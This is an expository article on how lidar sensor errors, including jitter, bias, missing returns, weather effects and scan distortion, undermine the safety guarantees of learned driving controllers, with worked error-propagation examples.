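# How lidar sensor noise affects the safety guarantees of learned driving controllers

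## Lidar driving policies and what a safety guarantee says

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor on a vehicle sends out laser light in many directions and times the reflections to measure the distances to the nearest surfaces. Many automated vehicles pass those distances to software that detects cars and people, and another program then plans a path. In some learned controllers, a neural network instead converts the distances directly into steering and speed commands. Researchers usually test such controllers, or prove them safe, with exact distances from a simulator or a formula. Real sensor measurements contain errors, so a controller that is safe with exact distances may not be safe with measured ones.

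### From travel time to a scan

A lidar finds the distance R to a surface from the time τ that light takes to get there and back: R = ½cτ, where c is the speed of light. Light returns from a wall 10 m away after about 67 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the reading by 15 cm. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, describes the most popular design, direct time of flight. The laser emits a pulse a few nanoseconds long, a photodetector turns the returning light into an electrical signal, and a timing circuit records when that signal crosses a threshold. The threshold must be well above the fluctuations that sunlight causes, and Guo sets it at five times their standard deviation. An echo too weak to reach the threshold gives no distance. Other lidars emit continuous light and calculate τ from the shift in phase or frequency between the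 outgoing and returning beams.

A scan is one set of such readings, and a beam is one direction in the scan together with its measured distance. Hokuyo's *UST-10/20LX* page describes a scanner small enough for a model car. It weighs 130 grams, covers 270° in steps of 0.25°, and completes a scan every 25 milliseconds. Hokuyo's *UST-10LX Specification* lists 1,081 measurement steps, which is 1,080 intervals plus one for the end point. All the beams lie in a single plane, so the scan is a flat slice of the surroundings at the height of the sensor.

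A policy is the learned function that maps a scan, and sometimes other inputs, to commands. Few policies take all 1,081 readings in a scan. In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 1:10-scale racing car. They keep the central 1,024 readings, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and average neighbouring pairs, which leaves 512. The network also receives the car's speed, its rate of turn and its previous command, and it outputs a steering angle and a target speed 40 times a second. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reduces the scan to ten averaged distances. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used only 21, 41 or 61 beams, because each extra beam made it harder to prove properties of the network.

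*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses a similar input at a larger scale, with recorded road traffic replayed in the simulator MetaDrive. Its policies received 120 lidar distances with a range of 50 m, plus 12 numbers that mark the edge of the road, the car's own motion and ten waypoints along the route. The policies output steering and acceleration. Here too the inputs run from 0 to 1, so if the scale is linear over the full range, a change of 0.01 in one lidar entry corresponds to half a metre.

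### Reading the scan directly or detecting objects first

MetaDrive's *Observation* page describes both kinds of input. The default is a vector of lidar distances, typically 240 for a single learning car, and the user can add the positions and headings of vehicles the car has perceived. A controller that uses only such a list of objects depends on the lidar indirectly, through a detector. The detector fits a shape to many points, so one bad reading on the side of a truck may change nothing, but if the detector fails, it may drop the truck from the list altogether.

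A policy that reads the scan directly feeds each distance, or an average that includes it, into the network's first layer, with no intermediate step to check whether a reading fits its neighbours. The network may learn to ignore an odd value, but the design doesn't force it to. For an object-based system, a safety argument can assume, for example, that the detector places every vehicle within 30 cm of its true position. A direct policy has no detected positions to bound, so the assumption has to be about hundreds of individual distances.

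Hand-written controllers steered directly from lidar scans before learned ones did. Follow-the-gap, a rule popular in small-car racing, finds the largest collision-free gap in the scan and steers towards its centre. Hunter and Enyioha (2026), in *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, trained a network to imitate a follow-the-gap driver. Trumpp and colleagues call such controllers reactive, in contrast to ones that follow a precomputed racing line and need the car's position on a map. A reactive controller doesn't use a map, so it has no stored wall positions to check a doubtful reading against.

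### The closed loop

Three equations describe a car under a lidar policy:

x' = f(x, u)

o = g(x) + e

u = π(o)

The state x is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next. In the study by Ivanov and colleagues, the state is four numbers (two for position, one for speed and one for heading), and the walls don't move. In traffic, the state includes every other vehicle. The action u is the command to the car, and x' is the state one control step later. A control step lasts a tenth of a second in the Ivanov study and a fortieth of a second in the racing work of Trumpp and colleagues. The function f is the car's dynamics.

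The function g gives the scan that a perfect sensor would return in state x. For a flat wall at perpendicular distance d, a beam at angle φ from the perpendicular has the exact reading d/cos φ. This reading changes quickly with angle when the beam runs nearly along the wall. With d = 1 m, turning the beam from 75° to 76° lengthens the exact reading from 3.86 m to 4.13 m. The error e has one entry per beam and includes random jitter, constant offsets and missing returns. If a wall is 1 m away along a beam, but the sensor receives no echo and records its maximum of 5 m, the entry for that beam is 4 m. The observation o is what the policy π receives. It also includes speed and other extra inputs, which the equations omit for brevity.

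An observation is clean when e is zero and noisy otherwise. With clean observations, the next state is x' = f(x, π(g(x))), so if f and π are deterministic, the starting state determines the whole drive. With noisy observations, an error changes the policy's action, which changes where the car goes and therefore where it takes the next scan. Adding noise to recorded scans and comparing the network's outputs misses this effect because the car's recorded path is fixed. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine the next scan.

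A fair comparison runs the same trained policy with noisy and with clean observations. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines excess risk under noise as the loss with noisy observations minus the loss with clean ones. Keswani and Bhattacharyya made this kind of comparison for driving by adding random noise to the lidar inputs of policies they had already trained.

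### Why noise hides the state

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most of these policies, normally assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the policy observes the present state. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* why observation noise breaks this assumption but action noise does not. If the steering motor wobbles, the policy still has access to the car's true state, and the wobble adds randomness to f. If the scan is wrong, the policy no longer has access to the true state x. A car 50 cm from a wall and a car 54 cm from it can produce the same reading, even though the best steering angle may differ. The problem is then partially observable, so a good policy must estimate the state as well as act on it.

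Earlier scans help with that estimate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the naive policy, which acts on the latest observation alone, with one that uses the whole history of observations and actions. The racing policy of Trumpp and colleagues takes the last four observations as input, which span 75 milliseconds. Averaging four independent readings of a fixed distance would halve the random error but leave a constant offset unchanged. At the simulator's top speed of 8 m/s, though, the distances change by up to 60 cm in that time.

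Even a noise-free scan omits part of the state. It contains no speeds, and two places in a long straight corridor can produce identical scans. Strictly, then, many of these problems are already partially observed without noise, and noise hides more of the state. This limits the policy's information, but a researcher analysing the policy can still work with the full state x. If a fixed policy uses only the latest scan and the errors are independent from one scan to the next, then x' = f(x, π(g(x) + e)) defines a Markov process in x. The researcher can simulate this process or bound where it goes. Safety results for noisy scans are therefore possible in principle, even though the policy never receives the true state.

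### Four kinds of safety result

A collision rate sounds like the weakest kind of result. Researchers run the policy many times and use the fraction of runs that end in a crash to estimate the crash probability. The estimate is more precise with more runs. Ten independent runs without a crash are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash probability of up to 26%, while a thousand lower that bound to 0.3%. The estimate applies to drives with the same kinds of roads, traffic and sensor as the test runs. The dependence on the sensor is easy to overlook because the calculation includes no explicit assumption about observations. If the simulator supplied the noise-free reading g(x) in every run, the result is an estimate for cars with perfect lidar.

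Constrained reinforcement learning tries to limit the average cost of unsafe events. Each unsafe event has a cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy J^C(π) ≤ κ. Here J^C is the expected total cost of a drive, with later costs discounted, and κ is the limit. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 to each time step with a collision and each time step off the road. Ignoring the discount, an average of 0.2 could mean one bad step in every tenth drive, or ten bad steps in one drive out of a hundred, so the limit doesn't bound the cost of any single drive. The limit is also only a target during training, and researchers still have to measure whether the finished network meets it. J^C depends on the lidar scans because it is an average over the drives that the policy produces from the scans it receives. Different scans lead to different actions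 and drives, which changes J^C but not κ.

Reachability verification covers every starting state in a chosen set, rather than an average over them. A program begins with that set and computes, step by step, a set large enough to contain every state that the loop could produce. If the computed set contains no unsafe state, no start in the original set leads to harm within the time considered. The computed set is larger than the true one, so a failed proof does not show that the car is unsafe. Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm-wide range in the middle of a hallway never comes within 0.3 m of either wall during 7 seconds of driving. They modeled the observation as a function g that describes the exact geometry of every beam, so a theorem about π(g(x)) does not account for the sensor error e. To cover errors, the program would have to follow π(g(x)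 + e) for every error in some permitted set, and the computed set of states would generally grow at each step.

A barrier function h takes the state x and returns a number that is zero or more when the car is safe, such as the distance to the nearest wall minus a margin. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the standard condition, which limits how fast h may fall by requiring its rate of change to stay at or above −αh(x) for a chosen α > 0. With α = 2 per second, a car with h = 1 m may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s, a car with h = 10 cm may approach at up to 0.2 m/s, and a car with h = 0 may not get any closer. A safety filter replaces the policy's action with the nearest action that meets the condition. The guarantee is that a car that starts safe stays safe for all time, whatever the policy. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety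 Filters* (2026) notes that the filter and the policy are fully decoupled, so the same filter can be used with any policy.

That promise holds only if the model of the car is right and in every state some available action satisfies the inequality, which is not automatic for a car with limited steering. The filter also needs x, or at least h(x). Hunter and Enyioha compute h from the shortest beam in the scan, and they state that this version gives up the classical guarantee and covers only the geometry as measured. If that beam reads 5 cm too long, the filter overestimates the clearance by 5 cm. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a study of small drones, describes robust variants that tighten the inequality to cover every state within a known uncertainty, which makes the bound on observation error an explicit assumption.

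Each of the four kinds of result can be tested by checking whether it still holds when g(x) is replaced by g(x) + e. The answer depends on which errors are considered. A collision rate or an average cost needs a probability distribution for e, and noise usually changes the number. A proof needs a set of permitted errors. Gaussian noise, the usual model, has no largest value, so a worst-case proof must cut it off somewhere. A cutoff at three standard deviations excludes only 0.27% of individual readings, but if the errors are independent, about 28% of scans with 120 beams and 95% of scans with 1,081 beams contain at least one reading beyond it.

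## Errors in lidar distance measurements

When a stationary lidar measures a plain wall, its readings scatter by about a centimetre, and a Gaussian describes that scatter well. The error e also has parts that this Gaussian does not describe. Some shift every beam by a similar few centimetres, and others change only a few beams, but by metres.

### Jitter, bias and rounding

Sunlight and the sensor's electronics add random fluctuations to the returning signal, which cause range noise, or jitter, by shifting when the signal crosses the detection threshold. A weak echo rises more slowly, so the same fluctuation shifts its crossing time further.

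Data sheets usually call the standard deviation of the jitter "precision" or "repeated accuracy", and a limit on the average offset, or bias, "accuracy". The table compares Hokuyo's small scanner with two lidars for larger vehicles, using figures from Hesai's *AT128P User Manual* (2026) and Ouster's *OS1 Rev6 datasheet*.

| | UST-10LX | AT128P | OS1 (Rev6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | ±4 cm | ±5 cm (typical) | ±3 cm (±10 cm on retroreflectors) |
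| Jitter (σ) | under 3 cm | 3 cm | 1 cm at 1–20 m, 2 cm at 20–50 m, 5 cm beyond |
| Rounding step | 1 mm | 4 mm | 3 mm |
| Range on a surface that reflects 10% of the light | 4 m | up to 210 m | 45 m |

Hokuyo measured bias and jitter on white paper, while Ouster measured jitter on a dark surface, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Guo complains that manufacturers' tests of ranging performance differ so much that they confuse buyers.

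A particular unit's jitter can also be far below the data-sheet limit. Xu and Schwertfeger (2019), in *Comparison and Evaluation of 2D and 3D Range Sensors*, pointed two UST-10LX scanners at a lacquered metal door from 2 m and 4 m. They fitted a straight line to the readings and found a mean squared deviation of 10 to 28 mm², so a typical point lay 3 to 5 mm from the line, compared with Hokuyo's limit of 30 mm. The test was easy because the target was smooth and the room was dark, and fitting a line hides any offset that all the beams share. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, found standard deviations of 0.8 cm on a reflective road sign, 1.3 cm on a dense hedge and 2 cm on a courtyard wall. A researcher held the lidar by hand in the courtyard, so hand movement may account for part of the 2 cm.

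Bias can be larger than jitter. *Experimental review of distance sensors for indoor mapping* (2021) fits the errors of another Hokuyo scanner, the UTM-30LX, with a normal distribution of mean 21.94 and variance 32.11. The standard deviation is about 5.7, so the bias is nearly four times the jitter. Bias can also drift as a lidar warms up. In hour-long tests in *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), with the lidar 1.45 m from a white wall, the measured distance changed during warm-up while the jitter stayed the same. The colour of the surface can also affect the measured distance. In *Physics-based Simulation of Continuous-Wave LIDAR for Localization, Calibration and Tracking* (2019), a Hokuyo scanner measured the dark squares of a checkerboard as closer than the white ones, and the researchers did not know exactly why.

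Bias is much larger for beams that hit a surface at a grazing angle. In *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling*, Laconte, Deschênes and colleagues (2018) rotated a wooden board in front of three lidars at distances of 1 to 10 m and tracked its true position with an interferometer accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. The bias was small while the board roughly faced the lidar but grew quickly as the beam became nearly parallel to it, exceeding 20 cm for one lidar at less than 10 m. A laser beam is a narrow cone, and on a slanted surface the near side of the lit patch returns much of the light early, so the echo peaks too soon and the measured distance is too short. The paper also cites earlier measurements in which the target seemed to move away as the angle grew, so the direction of the error may depend on the device.

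In a corridor, many of a car's lidar beams hit the walls at grazing angles. If a wall is 1 m to the side, a beam that travels 5.8 m to reach it hits at 80° from head-on. When Laconte and colleagues mapped a straight underground tunnel, their map curved in a direction that depended on which wall the lidar had been closer to. Repeating the same route bent the map the same way each time, which zero-mean noise would not do.

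Rounding adds very little error to the measured distance. If the rounding error is spread evenly over a step of size q, its standard deviation is q/√12, or 1.2 mm for a 4 mm step. Variances of independent errors add, so rounding to 4 mm steps increases a jitter of 30 mm to 30.02 mm.

### Beams that hit two surfaces

Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*, the data sheet for a later version of the OS1, lists a beam that is 9.5 mm wide at the sensor and spreads by 0.18°, so it is about 4 cm wide at 10 m and 17 cm at 50 m. At the edge of a parked car, part of this light returns from the car and the rest from whatever is behind it.

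When a lidar pulse hits two surfaces at different distances, each surface reflects an echo. If the echoes overlap, the lidar can report a distance between the surfaces, where there is no object. With a pulse 5 nanoseconds long, this can happen when the surfaces are less than about 75 cm apart. If they are further apart, the lidar receives two separate echoes, and the reported distance depends on its settings. Hesai's lidar can report the first, last or strongest echo, or certain pairs of these.

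Rife and Li tracked individual beams through 30 to 50 consecutive scans from a stationary lidar. For one beam pointed at a window, three of the 30 readings came from the glass, about 11.2 m away, and the others came from inside the room. Readings from beams that passed through trees jumped between branches and leaves up to 2 m apart. The scatter around each surface was small, so a single standard deviation for the whole set of readings would describe neither the scatter nor the jumps.

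### Missing returns

Distant and dark surfaces return weaker echoes, which a lidar may fail to detect. The UST-10LX can measure white paper up to 10 m away, but a surface that reflects 10% of the light only up to 4 m away. The chance of detection falls gradually with distance. For a 10% surface in bright sunlight, Ouster specifies a detection probability above 90% at 45 m and above 50% at 55 m. Near the end of its range, a lidar may therefore detect a dark car in one scan and miss it in the next.

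Shiny surfaces cause missing returns even at short range. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, a review of vehicle sensors, lists glass, water, retroreflectors and highly absorbent materials as sources of missing or unusual returns. Polished metal reflects most of the light in one direction, so little of it returns to the lidar unless the beam hits the metal nearly head-on. The reflected beam may also reach another object and return by the same route. In experiments reported in *Physics-based Simulation of Continuous-Wave LIDAR for Localization, Calibration and Tracking*, beams that hit a mirror gave the distance to the opposite wall, so the readings showed open space where the mirror stood.

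According to the *UST-10LX Specification*, the scanner outputs 65533 when there is no object or when the object reflects too little light. Software that reads this code as a distance in millimetres gets 65.5 m. Replacing the code with the maximum distance avoids this error but removes the difference between a failed measurement and a clear road, so a black car 6 m away can produce the same scan entries as empty space.

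### Rain, fog, snow and dust

Particles in the air reflect some of the laser light back to the sensor. If the lidar measures distance from this early echo, the reading is too short. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks the resulting scattered false points as the most severe effect of bad weather. The particles also weaken the echo from the real object by scattering light on the way out and back. Meteorologists define visibility in fog as the distance over which a light beam loses 95% of its strength. If that distance is 100 m, and fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, the echo from a car 50 m away is only 5% as strong as in clear air, because the light travels 100 m in total.

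Fog can produce false short readings in some lidar beams and missing returns in others. *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that in dense fog the usual method, which looks for peaks in the returning signal, discards most of the returns from objects. The dataset contains artificial fog and nearby vehicles, so the fraction may differ in natural fog. *Fog-FWL* proposes recording the whole returning signal so that software could recover some of the lost objects.

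TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* compared 100 scans of the same scene in clear weather and in heavy snow, and found a lower mean distance in snow because the lidar detected snowflakes instead of some of the objects behind them. *Effect of Snow on Automotive LiDAR Perception Under Controlled Climatic Chamber Conditions* (2026) measured how many points a lidar lost on a target by dividing the number it detected by the number in dry air. The lidar lost points faster when snowfall was more intense and when the sensor was tilted. Temperature matters because dry snow tends to stay in the air and reflect light, while wet snow sticks to the sensor window and can block a whole group of beams even if the air ahead is clear.

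Researchers disagree about how much of the measured loss is due to snow. One widely cited analysis found that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) notes that the analysis combined four datasets recorded with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the drop. It also criticises simulations that include falling snow but leave out the snow lying on cars and roads. Lying snow can affect a policy that steers directly from lidar. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu describes a network trained on summer and autumn drives that struggled in snowy open fields but drove cleanly in the forest. The network's input included the brightness of each echo as well as its distance, and the researchers suspect that the unfamiliar reflectivity of snow caused the problem.

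Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, ran lidars, radars and cameras outdoors in natural weather, around the clock for about two years, with fixed targets up to 250 m away and weather instruments across the site. Sensor performance correlated with rain rate or visibility in several cases. But water on the sensor windows and targets also reduced performance, and the researchers could not easily identify a rain rate or visibility beyond which a sensor becomes untrustworthy. A safety guarantee that holds in rain up to 10 mm per hour, for example, would need such a threshold.

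### Distortion from the car's own motion

A scanning lidar measures its beams one after another, and a moving car is in a slightly different place for each. The UST-10LX makes one turn in 25 ms, so it sweeps its 270° field of view in about 19 ms. At 8 m/s, the car travels 15 cm between the first beam and the last. At ten scans a second, Hesai's lidar takes about 50 ms to sweep its 120° field. A car on a motorway at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time.

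Turning can distort the scan more than driving straight. A car that turns at 2 radians per second rotates by 2.1° during the 19 ms sweep, which is more than eight times the gap between neighbouring beams. If a wall is 1 m to the side, the true distance to it along a beam is about 60 cm longer at 77.1° from the perpendicular than at 75°.

Each distance may be correct for the instant when the lidar measured it, but an error arises when software treats the list as a view from a single position, as the function g(x) does. Software can correct for this if it has a good estimate of the car's motion, but a policy that reads the raw scan receives the distorted list. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) includes motion blur among the real lidar effects that idealised simulators omit.

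### Mathematical models of the error

The simplest model adds an independent Gaussian error to each beam:

oᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here rᵢ, the i-th entry of g(x), is the exact distance along beam i, and oᵢ is the reading. The noise level σ is the same for every beam, and errors are independent across beams and scans. A constant b added to the right-hand side represents a bias.

A modeller can make the noise grow with distance by replacing σ with σᵢ = σ₀ + k·rᵢ. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks for LiDAR-Based Attitude Initialization of Rotating Spacecraft* (2026) uses σ₀ = 0.1 m and k = 0.01, so σᵢ is 0.2 m at 10 m and 1.1 m at 100 m. These values are for a spacecraft lidar and are much too large for the road lidars above, though the OS1's jitter also grows with distance. A constant σ may be good enough for a small indoor scanner, since Xu and Schwertfeger found that the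 UST-10LX's jitter was similar at 2 m and 4 m.

A lidar error model needs a separate term for missing returns. In the usual model, each beam reads the maximum distance with probability p and otherwise follows the Gaussian. If a wall is 3 m away, the maximum is 10 m and p is 2%, the missing returns alone raise the average reading by 14 cm and give the error a standard deviation of 98 cm. A Gaussian with σ = 98 cm would have the same spread but would change nearly every reading by tens of centimetres, whereas the missing-return model leaves 98% of readings accurate to within the jitter and makes the rest 7 m too long.

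Probabilistic robotics, the branch of robotics that represents sensors and motion with probability distributions, has a standard model that combines four kinds of reading. Thrun, Burgard and Fox describe it in their textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005). The probability density of a reading o, when the exact distance is r, is a weighted sum:

p(o | r) = w_hit·p_hit + w_short·p_short + w_max·p_max + w_rand·p_rand

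The four weights add up to 1. The components are:

- p_hit ∝ exp(−(o − r)² / 2σ²), for readings between 0 and the maximum distance R. This is the Gaussian jitter around the true distance.
- p_short ∝ exp(−λo), for readings between 0 and r. It covers objects in front of the expected surface. If snowflakes fill the air evenly, the chance that light passes them all falls exponentially with distance, so early hits are the most common. A larger λ means denser snow.
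- p_max puts all its probability on the reading R and represents missing returns.
- p_rand = 1/R, for readings from 0 up to R. It covers unexplained readings, such as those that occur when a scanner picks up another lidar's pulses.

The sign ∝ means that each formula still needs a factor that makes its total probability 1. The textbook introduced p_short mainly for people and other objects missing from a robot's map. In a driving simulation, other vehicles are already part of the state x and change r itself, so p_short should cover only rain, fog, snow and dust. The model has no specific term for readings that are too long because the beam passed through a window or bounced off a mirror. Only p_rand allows such readings, and it spreads them over all distances.

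For beams with several possible surfaces, Rife and Li use a sum of Gaussians instead:

f(o) = Σ αₗ N(o; μₗ, σₗ²)

Each surface l has a distance μₗ, a jitter σₗ and a share αₗ of the readings, and the shares add up to 1. A model with four such surfaces closely matched the readings of one beam through a tree. But Rife and Li fitted the values after recording the beam, and note that predicting them for a new beam is harder.

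### Errors that beams and scans share

All these formulas describe one beam at a time. To generate a whole scan, a simulator usually draws each beam's error separately. This may be reasonable for pure jitter, because *Experimental review of distance sensors for indoor mapping* tested the UTM-30LX and found no pattern in the order of the errors after accounting for the constant offset. But the larger errors come from surfaces, weather and temperature, which affect many beams together and last for many scans.

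If five adjacent beams each fail in 2% of scans and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same scan is 0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 312 million. At 40 scans a second, this would happen about once every 90 days. If the failures instead come from a shiny panel that is in front of those beams in 2% of scans, each beam still fails 2% of the time, but all five fail together in one scan out of 50, which is 6.25 million times as often. Counting each beam's failures separately would not distinguish the two cases.

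A panel only 5 cm wide can cover five beams of the UST-10LX at 2 m, because the beams span just 1°. The failures also persist while the panel stays in view, so driving past it for half a second produces 20 consecutive scans with the same gap. Under the independent model, the probability of this is effectively zero.

A simple way to simulate such holes is to make each beam's probability of failure depend on whether its neighbour failed. If 2% of beams fail, but a beam next to a failed one fails with probability 90%, the chance that five given adjacent beams all fail is 0.02 × 0.9⁴, or 1.3%. The same rule can make a beam's failure depend on whether it failed in the previous scan. Correlated Gaussian noise suits a slowly drifting bias, but it doesn't model readings that jump to the maximum distance.

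Rife and Li compared one beam's readings over time with its neighbours' readings in a single scan. Both sets usually clustered around the same surfaces, but in different proportions. Rife and Li suggest that software could use a large spread among neighbouring beams as an instant warning that a reading is unreliable. Beams in the interior of a missing panel would not trigger that warning, because they all give the maximum distance.

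Correlation also limits the benefit of averaging. If N readings each have noise level σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ·√((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

If the error of each lidar beam has a standard deviation of 3 cm, averaging 100 beams reduces it to 0.3 cm when the errors are independent, but only to 1 cm when the correlation between them is 0.1. With that correlation, averaging more beams can't reduce it below 0.95 cm. A network that learns to average neighbouring beams will therefore remove simulated independent noise better than the correlated errors of a real lidar.

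## How distance errors change the car's actions and path

The effect of a distance error depends on what the network computes from the scan and on whether the car's next actions correct the mistake or add to it. A policy that averages many beams steers almost the same way with noisy readings as with exact ones, but one that reacts to the shortest beam may brake too early if a reading places a wall a metre closer than it is.

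### From scan error to action error

Suppose a policy turns n beams into a steering angle u. Let Jᵢ be the change in u per metre of change in beam i while the other beams stay fixed. For a small scan error δo, the steering changes by approximately

δu ≈ Jδo = J₁δo₁ + … + Jₙδoₙ

Differentiating the network gives J, which differs from scan to scan. In many networks, each unit either passes on a weighted sum or outputs zero. For those networks, the rule is exact until the error switches a unit on or off.

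If the errors are independent, with noise level σ on every beam, they partly cancel and the variance of the action is

Var(δu) ≈ σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² = J₁² + … + Jₙ²

If the distance errors are correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the covariance of the actions is JΣJᵀ. Keswani and Bhattacharyya measured the spread of actions on recorded Waymo traffic and found that it depended strongly on the training method.

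A policy with 50 beams on each side of the car might turn the wheels 0.5° to the left for each extra metre on a left-hand beam, and 0.5° to the right for each extra metre on a right-hand beam. Then ‖J‖ is 5° per metre, and jitter of 3 cm gives a steering error with a standard deviation of 0.15°. A bias of 5 cm on every beam has no effect because the two sides cancel. If only the left-hand beams have this bias, which is plausible when the car runs close to a wall on that side, the wheels turn by 1.25°.

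A missing return changes a reading by metres, too much for a first-order rule. A worst-case bound covers errors of any size:

|π(o + e) − π(o)| ≤ L‖e‖

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a change in the policy's output and the change in the scan that caused it, taken over all possible scans. These include scans that no real sensor could produce, so L may be far larger than the slope at the scans a car meets on the road. L is also hard to compute exactly, and a common shortcut is to multiply the largest amplification factors of the layers to get an upper bound. If three layers can each amplify a change by up to a factor of 4, the bound is 64. This bound usually exceeds L, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the one that the next layer amplifies most.

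The bound would be loose even if L were known exactly, because random noise seldom points in the direction that changes the steering most. In the example above, 3 cm of jitter on 100 beams gives an error vector about 30 cm long. With L = 5° per metre, the bound is 1.5°, ten times the standard deviation of the actual steering error. If a single beam gets no return and reads 7 m too long, the bound is 35°, which is about as far as a car's front wheels can turn, so it excludes nothing.

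Random tests can only give a lower bound on L. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random observation errors of length 0.05 changed one driving policy's actions by at most 0.15 and another's by more than 0.2 in a few cases. L is therefore more than 4 for the second policy, in the network's own units, and a deliberately chosen error might show that L is much larger.

### Averages, shortest readings and speed estimates

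If 100 beams all hit a curved wall exactly 5 m away, with independent Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 m, the average of the readings has a standard deviation of 0.5/√100 = 0.05 m. The shortest reading averages 2.5σ (about 1.25 m) below the true distance, which puts the wall at about 3.75 m.

Repeating the scan doesn't remove this error, because the shortest reading varies by only about 0.2 m from scan to scan, around a value that is too small. The first-order rule wrongly predicts an error of 0.5 m in either direction with no bias. It fails here because all the beams tie for shortest in the clean scan, so even a tiny error changes which beam is shortest. At a more realistic σ of 3 cm, the shortest reading is 7.5 cm too short, which is a tenth of the clearance on each side for a point in the middle of a 1.5 m wide hallway.

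A policy that averages distances across the whole scan to reduce jitter could also miss a nearby person. If a person 2 m away covers three of 100 beams and the wall behind is 10 m away, the average falls by only 24 cm, while the shortest reading falls by 8 m. Taking the median of a few neighbouring beams would be a compromise, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to do this.

Speed estimates are much more sensitive to jitter than distances are. A single scan contains no speeds, so a policy that needs one has to compare scans. With two readings o₁ and o₂ taken Δt apart, the closing speed is (o₁ − o₂)/Δt, and its standard deviation is

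√2·σ/Δt

For σ = 0.03 m and Δt = 0.1 s, the error in the closing speed has a standard deviation of 0.42 m/s. If the car ahead is 10 m away and the gap is closing at 1 m/s, the true time to contact is 10 seconds. A speed error of one standard deviation changes the estimate to about 7 or 17 seconds. A constant bias in the distance readings doesn't affect the speed estimate because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other.

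A longer history of scans reduces the speed error. Trumpp and colleagues give their racing policy four scans that span 75 ms, and a straight line fitted to four such scans gives a speed error of 0.54 m/s at the same σ. Five scans over 0.8 seconds reduce the error to 0.05 m/s, but the estimate is then the average speed over that period, so a car that has just begun to brake will seem to be moving faster than it is. Combining beams also reduces the error, as long as the beams' errors are independent.

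### How the loop damps errors or builds them up

A car can't change direction instantly, so it averages out some of the jitter in its steering. For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travelling at 10 m/s ends up 32 cm to the side after one second if its steering is off by a constant 1°. If the steering error instead changes every tenth of a second, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1°, the sideways displacement after one second has a standard deviation of only 12 cm. With 40 independent errors a second, that standard deviation falls to 6 cm.

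The policy also corrects the car's position as it drives. For small deviations δx from the path the car would have followed with clean scans,

δx' ≈ Aδx + BJe

A describes how a deviation carries over to the next step when the policy reacts to clean scans, and B describes how an action affects the next state. In one dimension, let A = 0.9, so that the car removes a tenth of its sideways deviation at each step. If independent errors push the car sideways with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, its typical deviation is 2.3 cm, while a constant push of 1 cm per step leads to a deviation of 10 cm. If A is 1.05 instead, the policy steers the car away from the path and the deviation grows by 5% at each step, so a single push of 1 cm becomes more than 11 cm after 50 steps, even without further noise.

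A wrong turn caused by a distance error can leave the car close to a wall and pointing at it. If the policy was trained mostly on successful drives, its training data contains few scans from that position, so it may react badly even after the sensor has recovered.

A persistent gap is worse than jitter because the car's motion can make it larger. Suppose a shiny panel 50 cm wide returns no light, and the software records the maximum distance for every beam that hits it. At 5 m, the panel covers about 23 beams of a scanner with quarter-degree spacing. A policy that steers towards open space turns towards the panel, and by the time the car is 1 m away, the apparent opening covers 112 beams. Missing returns like these led to crashes when Ivanov and colleagues drove their small car in a real hallway.

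The order in which errors occur can matter as much as their size. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a truck with a commercial planner while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added noise to the other vehicle's perceived position, not to a lidar scan. The noise along the road had a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. In 2,000 runs with independent noise at each step, the truck never hit the other vehicle. They then trained a generative model to produce dangerous noise sequences. These sequences were about as likely as the random ones, but 3.1% of 300 runs ended in a collision. A reinforcement learning search that accepted less likely sequences caused collisions in 94.6% of runs.

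The likelihoods are similar because a zero-mean Gaussian gives an error of +1 m the same density as one of −1 m. Twenty errors with the same sign are therefore as likely as errors of the same sizes with any particular mixture of signs. But only two of the roughly one million possible sign patterns contain only one sign, so random sampling will almost never produce either. A real sensor with a drifting bias can produce such a pattern on every drive.

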